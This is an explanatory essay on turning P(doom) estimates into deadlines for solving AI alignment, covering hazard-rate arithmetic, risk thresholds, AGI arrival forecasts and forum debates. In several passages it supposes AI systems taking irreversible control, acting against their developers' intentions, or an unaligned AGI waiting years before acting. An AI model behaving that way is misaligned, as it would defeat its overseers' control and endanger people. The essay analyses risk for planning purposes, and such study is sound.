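# Turning estimates of AI catastrophe risk into estimates of the time left to solve alignment

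## What the question is and what goes into it

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. People in the AI industry commonly quote it as a single percentage. In October 2026, the economist Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. The percentage gives the size of the risk but not how much time is left to do something about it.

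Suppose Ana and Ben both put P(doom) at 20%, but Ana thinks the risk builds up evenly over five years and Ben thinks it builds up evenly over a century. Each would tolerate a 5% chance of catastrophe before a remedy is in place. Ana then has about fifteen months and Ben has twenty-five years, although they agree on P(doom).

The remedy is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and to keep doing so as it becomes more capable. Most of the worry is about systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most human work. Superintelligence is more capable still. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define it as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific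 and military ones. They expect it to follow quickly once AI reaches human-level generality, and to pursue goals of its own that are the wrong ones. Others think the interval between AGI and superintelligence could be longer. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* calls this interval the "superhuman gap" and measures it from the point when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If the danger begins only with superintelligence, the length of the gap adds directly to the time available to solve alignment.

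### What a P(doom) can mean

The probability is a subjective degree of belief. According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, a person who gives 20% does not mean that doom followed in 20% of past cases, since there are no such cases. Two people can give the same probability to quite different things.

People who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe may have different events in mind. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses the narrowest definition, restricting "x-risk" to extinction caused by AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, separates dying from having a bad future, and sees a good chance of bad futures in which humanity survives. For example, AI systems might take over and leave people alive. People might also gradually lose their say over the future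 without any identifiable seizure of power, which writers on the subject usually call disempowerment. A probability that covers all of these outcomes can't be lower than the probability of extinction alone, and it may be much higher.

Whether the catastrophe has a clear date also depends on the event chosen. Extinction has one, but gradual disempowerment may not. Even with a sudden takeover, the deadline for solving alignment is the point of no return, which may come years before the visible harm. If AI systems took irreversible control in 2032 and people died in 2040, a solution ready in 2036 would come too late. Other uses of P(doom) don't need a date. In Gowers's post, cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation, and the result is the same whether the danger falls in 2030 or 2090.

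Estimates also differ in the period they cover. The blog post *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes two safety researchers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Buck Shlegeris puts at "maybe 20%" the chance that within a year AI misalignment stops people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved, or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Shlegeris's figure is larger and his period is a tenth as long, but his event is far broader, so one person could hold both estimates without contradiction.

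The period attached to an estimate can also change when other people repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" in September 2026 and a few lines later describes it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to little more than four. If the risk were exactly 10% and built up evenly over the period, and the limit were 5%, Hubinger's wording would leave about five years and Shendruk's about two.

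Many estimates don't specify a time period. Bensinger and colleagues quote two remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. In one, Hinton says he would tell governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he puts the risk "of the existential threat" at more than 50% but gives no time period. The figures may differ because he changed his mind, or because the second refers to a broader event or a longer period.

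An undated estimate is most naturally read as the risk over the whole future. How much this differs from the risk in the years around the first AGI depends on one's view of alignment. If a method that works once keeps working at every level of capability, nearly all the risk falls in those years, and the undated estimate is close to the estimate for that period. If each more capable generation of AI brings a new alignment problem, the total risk keeps growing for as long as people keep building them.

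Finally, a P(doom) may or may not assume that someone builds the dangerous system. *The Problem* makes this assumption in its central claim, which is that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a figure of about 80% without that assumption. Most of the remaining 20% comes from the possibility that the US government stops everyone from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The writer's probability of catastrophe if someone builds it under present conditions would presumably be higher.

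The overall risk is the probability that AGI arrives multiplied by the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if it does. Someone who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 40% conditional risk should therefore put the overall risk from AGI built by then at 20%. Quoting the 40% as the overall risk would double the apparent danger. For someone deciding whether to build AGI, the 20% would understate the danger by half, because it includes the chance that AGI isn't built by 2040.

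For a deadline, the assumption about the remedy matters even more. Someone who gives researchers an even chance of solving alignment in time, and who sees a 40% risk if they fail and none if they succeed, will also say 20%, but that figure already includes the chance that they succeed. Working out how long researchers have requires the 40%, because that is the risk that builds up while no solution is in use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues in remarks reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that the number worth having is "action-conditional doom", the probability of catastrophe given that people take some particular course. Few of the percentages in circulation are conditional in this way.

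### From a probability to a date

A cumulative risk curve shows the probability that the catastrophe has happened by each date from the end of 2026 to the end of 2126. It starts at zero and climbs. Ana's curve rises steeply to 20% by the end of 2031 and then stays flat. Ben's rises gradually and reaches 20% only at the end of 2126.

The acceptable risk threshold is the highest cumulative risk that someone is willing to allow before a solution is in place. The deadline is the date when the cumulative risk curve reaches that threshold. With a threshold of 5%, Ana's deadline is in the spring of 2028 and Ben's is at the end of 2051.

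Stating the period, as Ana and Ben do, narrows the answer but doesn't determine it. Clara agrees with Ben about the event, the century and the 20%. But she thinks AI will be harmless until the end of 2030, the whole risk will build up evenly over the following ten years, and the world will be safe afterwards. Her curve crosses 5% in mid-2033, about eighteen years before Ben's.

Ben and Clara differ in their hazard rates, meaning the risk per year at a given time if the catastrophe has not yet happened. If the curve stands at 10% and the hazard rate for the coming year is 2%, the curve rises by 1.8 points, because the 2% applies only to the 90% of cases in which the catastrophe has not happened. Clara's hazard rate is zero, then high, then zero again, but her curve never falls as the date moves later, because it shows cumulative probability. A safe world in 2060 does not cancel the risk people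 ran in the 2030s. New evidence can shift the whole curve, and the deadline shifts with it.

Some curves never reach the threshold. If Ben accepted a 25% risk, he would have no deadline within the century, because he puts the risk over that period at 20%. At the other extreme, a person who accepts no risk runs out of time as soon as the hazard rate rises above zero.

The threshold also needs a starting date. If Ben gets through the first quarter-century, to the end of 2051, without a catastrophe, he may be tempted to allow himself a fresh 5% from that day. His curve, recalculated for a world that has survived so far, would give him almost twenty-four more years. Someone who keeps renewing the allowance can run a large total risk without ever exceeding the limit. The deadline is also the date by which a solution has to be in use, so the research has to finish early enough to leave time for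 putting the idea into working systems.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea appears in roughly this form in a reader's comment on "10-90", a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. "10-90" complains that 15% and 30%, as forecasts about AI, feel like basically the same number, and asks for examples and scenarios before anyone reduces an estimate to a single figure. The commenter replies that one way to make such probabilities "actionable" is to convert them into estimates of how much time remains to find a solution for AI safety. The commenter adds that the answer depends on "the shape of probability curve and our lowest acceptable risk estimate". The second phrase has to mean the most risk that people will accept, since the lowest acceptable risk is literally zero. The commenter gives neither a curve nor a figure for this maximum.

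A similar idea is several years older. In a comment collected in *All of avturchin's Comments + Replies*, the existential-risk researcher Alexey Turchin, writing as avturchin, objected to planning around the median forecast for transformative AI, the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. He wrote that on that plan "we will be 50 per cent dead before that moment", and suggested having protective measures ready by the date of a 10% chance instead. His 10% is a point on an arrival curve, which gives the probability that the technology exists by each date, whereas Ana and Ben's curve gives the probability of catastrophe. The two curves nearly coincide for someone who thinks that unaligned AI would almost certainly be fatal soon after it arrived. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe given arrival at 10%, a 10% chance of arrival is only about a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the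 same rule is much stricter.

### What people dispute

People disagree about three parts of the conversion: the shape of the risk curve, the acceptable level of risk, and whether extra time makes the outcome safer. The shape of the curve determines whether a given total risk falls mostly in the next few years or mostly later. The acceptable risk depends on what people stand to gain by going ahead and on who bears the danger, so it can't come from a forecast. The rule gives the date when cumulative risk reaches the acceptable level, but a later date helps only if people use the years before it to make progress on alignment. If they do, the risk of deploying a superintelligence falls the longer its builders wait, even while the cumulative risk from everything else in the world keeps rising.

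Different answers lead to four views of what to do with the conversion. In the most cautious view, the deadline is the date by which there is a 10% chance of AGI, and protective measures should be ready by then. A second view is that no single date is enough to plan around, and that plans should use the whole probability distribution of arrival dates, with some effort aimed at an early arrival and some at a late one. A third view, closer to economics, is that the limit depends on what people lose in each year of delay, with more risk being acceptable when the loss is greater. The fourth view is that nobody should convert these numbers at all, in part because, as Yudkowsky objects, people who give the same number "may have wildly different models" of how the catastrophe would come about.

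## How the shape of the curve changes the deadline

Ana, Ben and Clara all put the risk at 20%, yet with a 5% limit their deadlines range from 2028 to 2051. They differ only in how they think the hazard rate changes over time. Anyone who can give a hazard rate for every future date can turn those rates into a cumulative risk curve and find the deadline for any limit.

### From a hazard rate to a deadline

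The arithmetic is easiest in whole years. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in one year is one minus that year's risk, and the probability of avoiding it for several years is the product of those yearly probabilities. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán applies this rule to any sequence of yearly risks. In one example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century. Raising 0.997771 to the 100th power gives 0.80, so the risk over the century is 20%.

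Dividing time into shorter and shorter slices turns the long product into one expression. For a small risk x, 1 − x is almost exactly e to the power −x, where e is the constant 2.718, and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t, and H(t) for the hazard summed from today until t, which is the area under the hazard curve. The probability of reaching t without a catastrophe is then exp(−H(t)), meaning e to the power −H(t), and the cumulative risk is

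F(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t))

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The summed hazard is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. The difference between the two grows at higher levels, and a probability of 75% corresponds to a summed hazard of about 1.39. A hazard rate can also exceed 1. At the end of Gan's main scenario it is 1.20 a month, which would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed at that level.

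To find the deadline T for a limit θ, set F(T) equal to θ and solve:

H(T) = −ln(1 − θ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes exp. The right-hand side converts the limit into an allowance of summed hazard, which is 0.0513 for a 5% limit and 0.1054 for a 10% limit. The deadline T(θ) is the first date on which the summed hazard reaches the allowance. F turns a date into a probability, and T, its inverse, turns that probability back into the date.

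A risk limit sets no deadline if the total risk over all time never reaches it. For the curve to level off below 100%, the hazard summed over the whole future must be finite (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*). A hazard can fall towards zero too slowly to meet this condition. Suppose the hazard t years from now is 1% a year divided by (1 + t/10)². The sum over all time is then 0.1 and the total risk is 9.5%, so a 5% limit gives a deadline ten and a half years away and a 10% limit gives none. If the hazard never dropped below some fixed level above zero, however small, every limit short of 100% would have a deadline.

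### One total risk, three curves

Suppose three people agree on a risk of 20% over 50 years, which means a summed hazard of −ln 0.8, or 0.2231, at year 50. The first thinks the hazard is constant, at about 0.45% a year. The second thinks it rises with the square of time, from almost nothing to 1.3% a year at year 50, so the summed hazard grows with the cube of time. The third thinks the hazard is highest now and falls to 0.22% a year by year 50, so the summed hazard grows only with the square root of time. On this third view, the cumulative risk is already 3.1% after one year.

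| Hazard rate | Summed hazard H(t) | Years until 1% | Years until 5% | Years until 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2231 × (t/50) | 2.3 | 11.5 | 23.6 |
| Rising with the square of time | 0.2231 × (t/50)³ | 17.8 | 30.6 | 38.9 |
| Falling | 0.2231 × √(t/50) | 0.1 | 2.6 | 11.1 |

Readers can check the 5% entry for the rising hazard by dividing the allowance of 0.0513 by 0.2231, which gives 0.230. The cube root of that is 0.613, and 0.613 times 50 years is 30.6 years. With a 1% limit, the deadlines range from about five weeks to almost eighteen years.

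Ana's and Ben's curves are straight lines, so their hazard rises slightly over time. A straight line from zero to 20% over 50 years adds the same number of percentage points each year while fewer cases remain free of catastrophe, so the hazard rises from 0.4% a year to 0.5%. The risk reaches 5% after 12.5 years, compared with 11.5 years under a constant hazard that also reaches 20% in 50 years.

The order of the deadlines reverses for limits above 20%. If each pattern continued past year 50, the cumulative risk would reach 25% after 54 years with a rising hazard, 64 with a constant one and 83 with a falling one. So a person who expects the danger to grow has more time than someone who expects it to stay constant or fall if the limit is below 20%, but less time if the limit is higher.

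A constant hazard is the simplest model in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. It gives the world a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the model to AI systems that fail at long tasks, and shows that under any constant hazard the time to a 20% chance of failure is about a third of the time to a 50% chance. In the table's first row, the risk reaches 20% after 50 years and would reach 50% after 155.

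Gan's scenario has a much steeper curve than any in the table. It begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later with one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The probability that humans irreversibly lose control during that period is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three quarters of the summed hazard falls in the last three months. By Gan's equations, the cumulative risk reaches 5% after about seven months and 10% after about ten. If the hazard were constant and the total risk were still 75%, the cumulative risk would reach 5% in under three weeks and 10% in six weeks.

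Gan assumed that concentration of danger at the end rather than measuring it. Most hazard curves for events that have never happened also rest on assumptions. Sepulveda-Jimenez used three different hazard structures to estimate the probability that civilization collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years, based on forecasts of extinction by 2100 that experts and forecasters gave in a tournament. The central estimates ranged from about 1% to about 49%, and almost all of the spread came from the choice of structure.

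### Risk that comes only with AGI

Many people think that today's AI can't cause the catastrophe and that the danger begins with AGI. Their curve depends on when AGI arrives. Let G(t) be the probability that AGI exists by date t, and let p be the conditional risk. If the catastrophe follows at once when it follows at all, and p is the same whenever AGI arrives, then

F(t) = p × G(t)

The risk reaches the limit when G(t) equals θ/p, so the deadline is the date by which AGI has probability θ/p of having arrived. With a conditional risk of 20% and a 5% limit, that probability is 25%. With the same conditional risk, a 10% limit puts the deadline at the median arrival date, and a limit above 20% gives no deadline, because the risk would be only 20% even if AGI were certain to arrive. Someone who puts the conditional risk at 90% and sets a 5% limit has to be ready by the date when AGI has a 5.6%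 chance of having arrived.

If the dangerous systems come three years after AGI, the deadline moves three years later. A difference in risk between early and late AGI can matter more. Suppose the conditional risk is 40% if AGI arrives in the earliest quarter of its probability distribution, because researchers would have had little time to prepare, and 13.3% if it arrives later. The average risk is still 20%, but the cumulative risk reaches 5% when the probability that AGI has arrived is only 12.5%.

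For most limits, the formula uses the early part of the arrival curve, but forecasters often report only the median, so filling in the rest requires assuming a form for the curve. In *What’s a good probability distribution family*, a LessWrong question thread, readers suggest several families. One reader calls the log-normal (a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time) a good first guess, but thinks it gives too little weight to very early and very late dates. That reader's alternatives include the log-logistic, which gives those dates more weight.

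The choice between a log-normal and a log-logistic curve has little effect on a 5% limit. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 14 years and a 90% chance within 34 years. The chance reaches 25% after 8.8 years on a log-normal curve and 9.0 years on a log-logistic one. An ordinary bell curve through the same two points gives 3.5 years, but it also puts 18% of the probability before today, so it is a poor choice for an event that hasn't happened yet. Surveys that ask for several dates reduce how much we have to assume about the curve's shape.

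### State risk and transition risk

A constant hazard adds risk every year, while the formula for AGI adds risk only when one event occurs. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular state, and a step risk, or transition risk, as one that comes from moving to a new state. Asteroids are a state risk, since the chance of a large impact by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk.

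In Gan's model, AI development carries both kinds of risk. Deployed models pose a state risk, because the longer they are in use, the more chances they have to act against their developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, poses a transition risk, which depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides the risk the same way. In both models, slower development adds state risk because the world spends longer at each level of capability. It does not change transition risk unless the extra time produces safety research.

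The mixture of the two determines how far the deadline moves if AGI comes later than expected. Suppose the probability that AGI has arrived rises by 2.5 points a year and the conditional risk is 20%. With no other danger, the cumulative risk reaches 5% after ten years. Now add a state risk of 0.1% a year from AI systems already in use. The chances of escaping each danger multiply, so

F(t) = 1 − exp(−0.001t) × (1 − 0.2 × G(t))

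and the deadline comes after 8.4 years. If governments hold AGI back by five years, the new deadline is 12.6 years away. The delay has moved it by only 4.2 years, because the state risk kept accumulating in the meantime. If all the risk were state risk from existing systems, holding back AGI wouldn't move the deadline at all.

Faster progress can bring the deadline forward and still lower the total risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. Suppose the world goes through ten years with a hazard of 0.2% a year, then twenty years at 1%, and is safe afterwards. The total risk is 19.7%, and the cumulative risk reaches 5% after 13.1 years. At twice the speed, each stage lasts half as long and the total risk falls to 10.4%, but the cumulative risk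 reaches 5% after 9.1 years because the more dangerous stage starts sooner. Choosing the plan with the later deadline would therefore mean accepting nearly twice the total risk.

The result assumes that the danger is state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if every new technology carries a fixed one-time risk, going faster only brings the same risks forward. Their simple model also speeds up all technologies equally, including protective ones.

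### The time of perils

Writers on existential risk use the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" for a temporary peak in the hazard, like Clara's. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord described the present era as "a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey". Philosophers usually model the peak as lasting for centuries. *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing existential risk, formalizes it with a risk of r in each of N centuries and a much lower risk in every century after that. The cumulative risk at the end of the peak is 1 − (1 − r)^N, or about 49% for three centuries at 20% each, and the curve is nearly flat from then on.

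The hazard may not drop, and *High risk, low reward* argues that the hypothesis of a drop is not well supported. Carl Shulman, quoted on the EA Forum, expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries. His reasons include immunity to natural disasters through wealth and technology, and cheap ways of detecting and blocking biological threats. The research organisation Rethink Priorities examines a version centred on AI, in which the danger comes mainly from unaligned systems and ends when people deploy aligned ones. It notes that AI could instead make people richer but no safer, speed up other dangerous technologies such as bioengineering, or end this period of high risk only for another to follow. Rethink Priorities gives this version a low probability, partly because the version includes moral claims about the value of the far future, which a deadline doesn't depend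 on.

The more serious problem for a deadline is that the curve in this version levels off because alignment gets solved, so it already assumes the solution. On the curve that sets the deadline, the hazard stays high until something other than solving alignment ends it, such as a lasting ban on building dangerous systems. Gan's 75% rests on a similar assumption. It covers only the 18 months of rapid development, as if the danger stopped there, for instance because a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors.

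The assumption about what happens after 2040 often makes no difference when the limit is low. Clara's curve reaches 5% in mid-2033, long before her peak ends. If she accepted 25%, she would have no deadline, because she thinks the world is safe after 2040. If the hazard instead stayed at its level at the end of 2040, about 2.5% a year, the risk would reach 25% in mid-2043.

### A hazard that keeps doubling

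One commenter in *What's a good probability distribution family* argues that a 10% chance of AI by 2040 means the same thing as a 90% chance, since either way the end comes in the 2040s. The commenter reasons that computing power grows exponentially under Moore's law and that the risk from AI is proportional to the computing power available, so the cumulative risk rises from substantial to nearly certain within a few years.

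If the hazard doubles every two years, the summed hazard soon doubles every two years too. The summed hazard is 0.105 at a 10% risk and 2.303 at a 90% risk, about 22 times as much. Growing that much takes about four and a half doublings, or about nine years. If the risk reaches 10% at the end of 2040, it reaches 90% in late 2049, so the commenter is right about the 2040s on this assumption.

The commenter's other figures follow the same pattern. The commenter suggested a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. The rise from 10% to 50% implies a hazard that doubles about every 22 months, and so does the rise from 50% to 99%.

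For planning, though, the two statements about 2040 imply very different deadlines. With a 10% limit, someone who puts the risk at 10% by the end of 2040 has fourteen years from the end of 2026. Someone who puts it at 90% by then passes 10% in mid-2032, so has five and a half years. That gap of several years is large for someone who has to finish a research programme first, even if it looks small to someone asking in which decade the world ends.

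The claim fails if the hazard is constant. If the risk reaches 10% in ten years, the hazard is about 1.05% a year, and the risk doesn't reach 90% until more than 218 years from now.

Nobody has shown that the hazard grows in proportion to computing power. In Gan's scenario, computing power grows eightfold over the 18 months while the hazard grows about 255-fold. The hazard could also stay at zero through many doublings of computing power if AI is harmless below some level of capability. Another commenter in the thread objects that even someone who accepts exponential growth should be very unsure of its rate, and that this uncertainty makes the date by which catastrophe is nearly certain much later. For example, if the hazard is equally likely to double every two years or to stay constant, and either way the risk of catastrophe reaches 10% after 14 years, the combined risk passes 50% after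 about 22 years but doesn't reach 90% until about year 214. It takes that long because there is a 50% chance that the hazard stays constant.

### When the hazard rate itself is uncertain

Most people who estimate the risk don't know the hazard rate and would spread their belief over several values. Suppose someone thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1% a year, and is sure it stays constant. Their average estimate of the hazard is 2.55% a year today, but falls to about 1.0% after thirty years without a catastrophe.

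The average hazard drops because survival is evidence for the lower hazard. A world with the higher hazard has a 22% chance of surviving thirty years, and a world with the lower hazard has a 97% chance. After thirty safe years, the person should therefore cut the probability of the higher hazard from 50% to 0.22/(0.22 + 0.97), or about 19%. The new average is 19% of 5% plus 81% of 0.1%, or 1.0%. After sixty safe years it would be 0.35%. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) states the general result that, with two constant hazards, the overall hazard always falls and approaches the lower of the two.

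The same effect occurs in human mortality. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) models people who carry different numbers of early-life vulnerabilities, each of which adds a constant hazard. Those with more vulnerabilities die sooner, so the average hazard among the survivors falls even though no individual becomes safer. According to the paper, Vaupel and Yashin showed in 1985 that a mixture of constant hazards behaves this way. With AI there is only one world, and a person's estimate of its hazard falls the longer it survives.

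The deadline in this situation comes from averaging the curves, not the dates. With a 5% limit, the higher hazard gives a deadline in one year and the lower one in 51 years, so averaging the dates would give 26 years. But the cumulative risk, averaged over the two possibilities, reaches 5% after only 2.1 years, because the higher hazard, 5% a year with a probability of one half, produces most of that risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) gives the rule for any number of possible hazards, which is to weight each survival curve by the probability of its hazard and add the results.

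Uncertainty about the hazard hardly changes the deadline for a strict risk limit, which comes after 2.1 years, compared with 2.0 for a known hazard of 2.55%. It changes the later part of the curve much more. The risk reaches 50% after 27 years with the known hazard and after almost 58 with the uncertain one.

A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, treats the arrival of AGI in a similar way. It counts each period without AGI as a failed trial and starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n straight failures. The chance is one in 12 after ten failures and one in 52 after fifty. The report finds severe problems with applying the rule directly and replaces it with a broader family of rules, but the estimate still depends on how many trials have failed.

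Years without a catastrophe lower the estimate of a danger only if that danger could have caused one during those years. In the mortality model, surviving the dangers of old age is no evidence about how many early vulnerabilities a person carries. Similarly, thirty years without AGI would be no evidence about how dangerous AGI is. They could lower the estimated chance that AGI arrives the next year, but not the estimated risk of catastrophe if it does.

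### Recomputing after some safe years

Suppose the world has survived to year s. The probability of a catastrophe between s and a later date t is then

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

which is the same as 1 − exp(−(H(t) − H(s))). The first form removes the risk already behind and rescales what is left, because the cases in which the catastrophe came early are no longer possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the equivalent rule for survival probabilities and notes that the constant hazard is the only one without memory, meaning that the outlook after any number of safe years is the same as at the start.

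Applied to the three people who began with 20% over 50 years, the rule gives these results after ten safe years:

| Hazard rate | Risk run in the first 10 years | Risk over the remaining 40 | Years until a fresh 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4% | 16.3% | 11.5 |
| Rising with the square of time | 0.2% | 19.9% | 21.0 |
| Falling | 9.5% | 11.6% | 12.9 |

The person with the falling hazard started with 2.6 years and now has almost thirteen. The person with the rising hazard has lost nearly ten years, because the years that have passed carried almost no risk and almost all of it is still ahead.

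In the last column, everyone gets a new 5% allowance at year 10. Someone who meant the 5% as a limit on the total has to subtract the risk already used by then. The remaining allowance is (θ − F(s))/(1 − F(s)). With a constant hazard, it is about 0.7% at year 10, which lasts another year and a half and gives the original deadline of 11.5 years. With the falling hazard, the total passed 5% in year 3, so no allowance is left.

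When the risk comes only with AGI, the new deadline depends on whether AGI has arrived as well as on survival. If AGI has not arrived by year s, the arrival curve needs rescaling, but the conditional risk stays the same. For example, someone with a conditional risk of 20% might reach the date by which they originally gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving, and find that it hasn't. If they then accept another 5% risk of catastrophe, they have until the date by which they originally gave AGI a 44% chance of arriving. If AGI has arrived and no catastrophe has followed, the simple formula puts the remaining risk at zero. Someone who thinks an unaligned AGI might wait years before acting needs a curve that includes the delay.

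### When a small change in the limit matters most

Raising the limit always adds time, and it adds more when the curve is flatter at the deadline. An extra percentage point adds roughly 0.01/(h(T) × (1 − θ)) years, where h(T) is the hazard rate at the deadline. In the constant-hazard example, that is about 2.4 years near a 5% limit.

When the hazard rises over time, the curve is flat at first, so a small change to the limit moves the deadline most when the limit is strict. On the rising curve in the example, raising the limit from 1% to 2% adds 4.7 years to the deadline, while raising it from 9% to 10% adds only 1.4. On the falling curve, the first change adds about four months and the second adds 2.2 years.

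The extreme case is a curve that has almost levelled off. Purely as an illustration, Muñoz Morán uses a yearly risk of 0.2229% for a century and 0.01% after that. A 20% limit on total risk then gives a deadline in 100 years, and a 25% limit gives one in about 745 years. Two people who agree on the forecast but differ by five percentage points on acceptable risk could therefore set deadlines more than six centuries apart. If the yearly risk had stayed at 0.2229%, their deadlines would be 29 years apart.

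When the curve is steep, people can disagree widely about the limit and still agree about the deadline. If everyone knew that a company would switch on a superintelligence on a particular day, with a 20% chance of catastrophe and no danger before then, that day would be the deadline for every limit below 20%. In Gan's scenario, the risk passes 50% about a month before it reaches 75%, so someone who raised their limit from 50% to 75% would gain only about a month.

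## The view that the deadline is the date of a 10% chance

The headline figure in an AGI forecast is usually the median arrival date. Even if the forecast is sound, protective work scheduled to finish on that date has a 50% chance of being too late. People accept that risk in many ordinary projects because they can still finish them late. Nobody can finish alignment work after an unaligned AI has taken over, whereas finishing ten years early would only waste some money and misdirect some effort.

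One forum comment compares the median year for AI with life expectancy. If life expectancy is 75 years, the commenter writes, then "in the half of the worlds I will die before 75". The commenter argues that people who plan around the median year have likewise accepted losing half of humanity's futures. Another reader pointed out that life expectancy is a mean, not a median. Someone then looked up the figures for men and found a mean of 76, a median just past 80 and a most common age at death of 86.

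The correction invalidates the comparison but not the argument, since AI forecasts do report medians. The mean would be a worse date to plan for. Early deaths pull the mean lifespan below the median, so fewer than half of men die before reaching the mean. Forecasts of AI tend to have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean above the median. In the commenter's example, the chance of arrival is 10% by 2030, 50% by 2100 and 90% by the year 3000. The mean falls well after 2100, so a plan timed to it would be too late in more than half of cases. A plan timed to the median, 2100, would still not allow for the 10% chance of arrival by 2030.

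### Working back from the date

In *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, Hepburn (2021) bases a research schedule on an early date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For ease of demonstration, Hepburn assumes a 10% chance that it arrives by 2036 and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2051, and takes 2036 as the deadline.

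A solution has to be in use by then, about 170 months after the post. Hepburn allows five years between the first whiteboard sketch of the idea and its use in real systems, so the sketch is due in 2031. People also tend to underestimate how long projects take, so Hepburn halves the time remaining, which moves the target to 2026. (The post gives 104 months for the 2031 date, where 170 minus 60 is 110, but the error doesn't change the target year.) The method thus turns a median thirty years away into a target less than five years away, which is tight for someone who still has to study before doing any research.

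The schedule is stricter than a 10% risk of being late would require. A project that kept to it would have a solution in use by 2031. On a log-normal curve through Hepburn's two dates, transformative AI has only about a 2% chance of arriving by then. The risk of being late rises to 10% only if the research takes twice as long as planned.

A reader objected that nobody in 2026 could be confident a newly written method would work on the systems of 2050, because nobody knows how machine learning will behave as it scales up. Hepburn replied that 2050 is only the median and that the plan finishes in 2036. The reader answered that alignment research is much harder while models are small, and wanted to test any method on an AI about as intelligent as a dog, even if no such AI was likely by 2036. If the reader is right, some of the research has to wait for the technology, and setting an early target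 won't make that research possible sooner.

When the 10% date is close, subtracting lead time can also put the deadline in the past. In June 2026, Astral Codex Ten gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median was eight years away, but the 10% date had to be before 2027. With five years of lead time, the whiteboard idea would have been needed by around 2021.

### Colbourn's two deadlines

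In *AGI x-risk timelines* (2022), Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, asked forecasters to lead with the date of a 10% chance and proposed that date as the deadline for solving alignment. He wrote that a 10% chance of AGI within ten years means "crunch time", and that a consensus was forming around odds of that size. His main evidence was the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10% within 14 years.

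A reader replied that one person's estimate, even one informed by many experts, doesn't show that the experts agree, and that the estimate covered 14 years rather than ten. Colbourn conceded that Karnofsky's figure implied perhaps 6% or 7% within ten years, but said the difference would hardly change what he did. Someone with access to a 2019 survey of researchers then gave its figure as about 8% by 2032. Colbourn wanted the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good, to put 100 to 1,000 times more resources into the problem. The gap between 7% and 10% matters little to that appeal, but it could move a deadline by up to four years.

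By January 2026 the deadline had moved much closer. *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) put the 10% date in 2026 itself. AGI forecasts in general had also shortened. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was once 50 years away, but by February 2026 forecasters there gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. A researcher who had planned around the 2022 post's ten years would have lost six of them because the forecasts changed.

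The 10% for 2026 comes from a page that combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. The page gives a range of dates with an 80% chance of containing the arrival of AGI, which leaves about a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the range and 10% that it arrives after. The range began in 2027, and Colbourn took "before the lower bound" to mean before the start of that year. He acknowledged that other forecasts put the 10% date in 2027, but thought this made the situation only slightly less urgent. However, when a deadline is less than twelve months away, another year at least doubles the time available.

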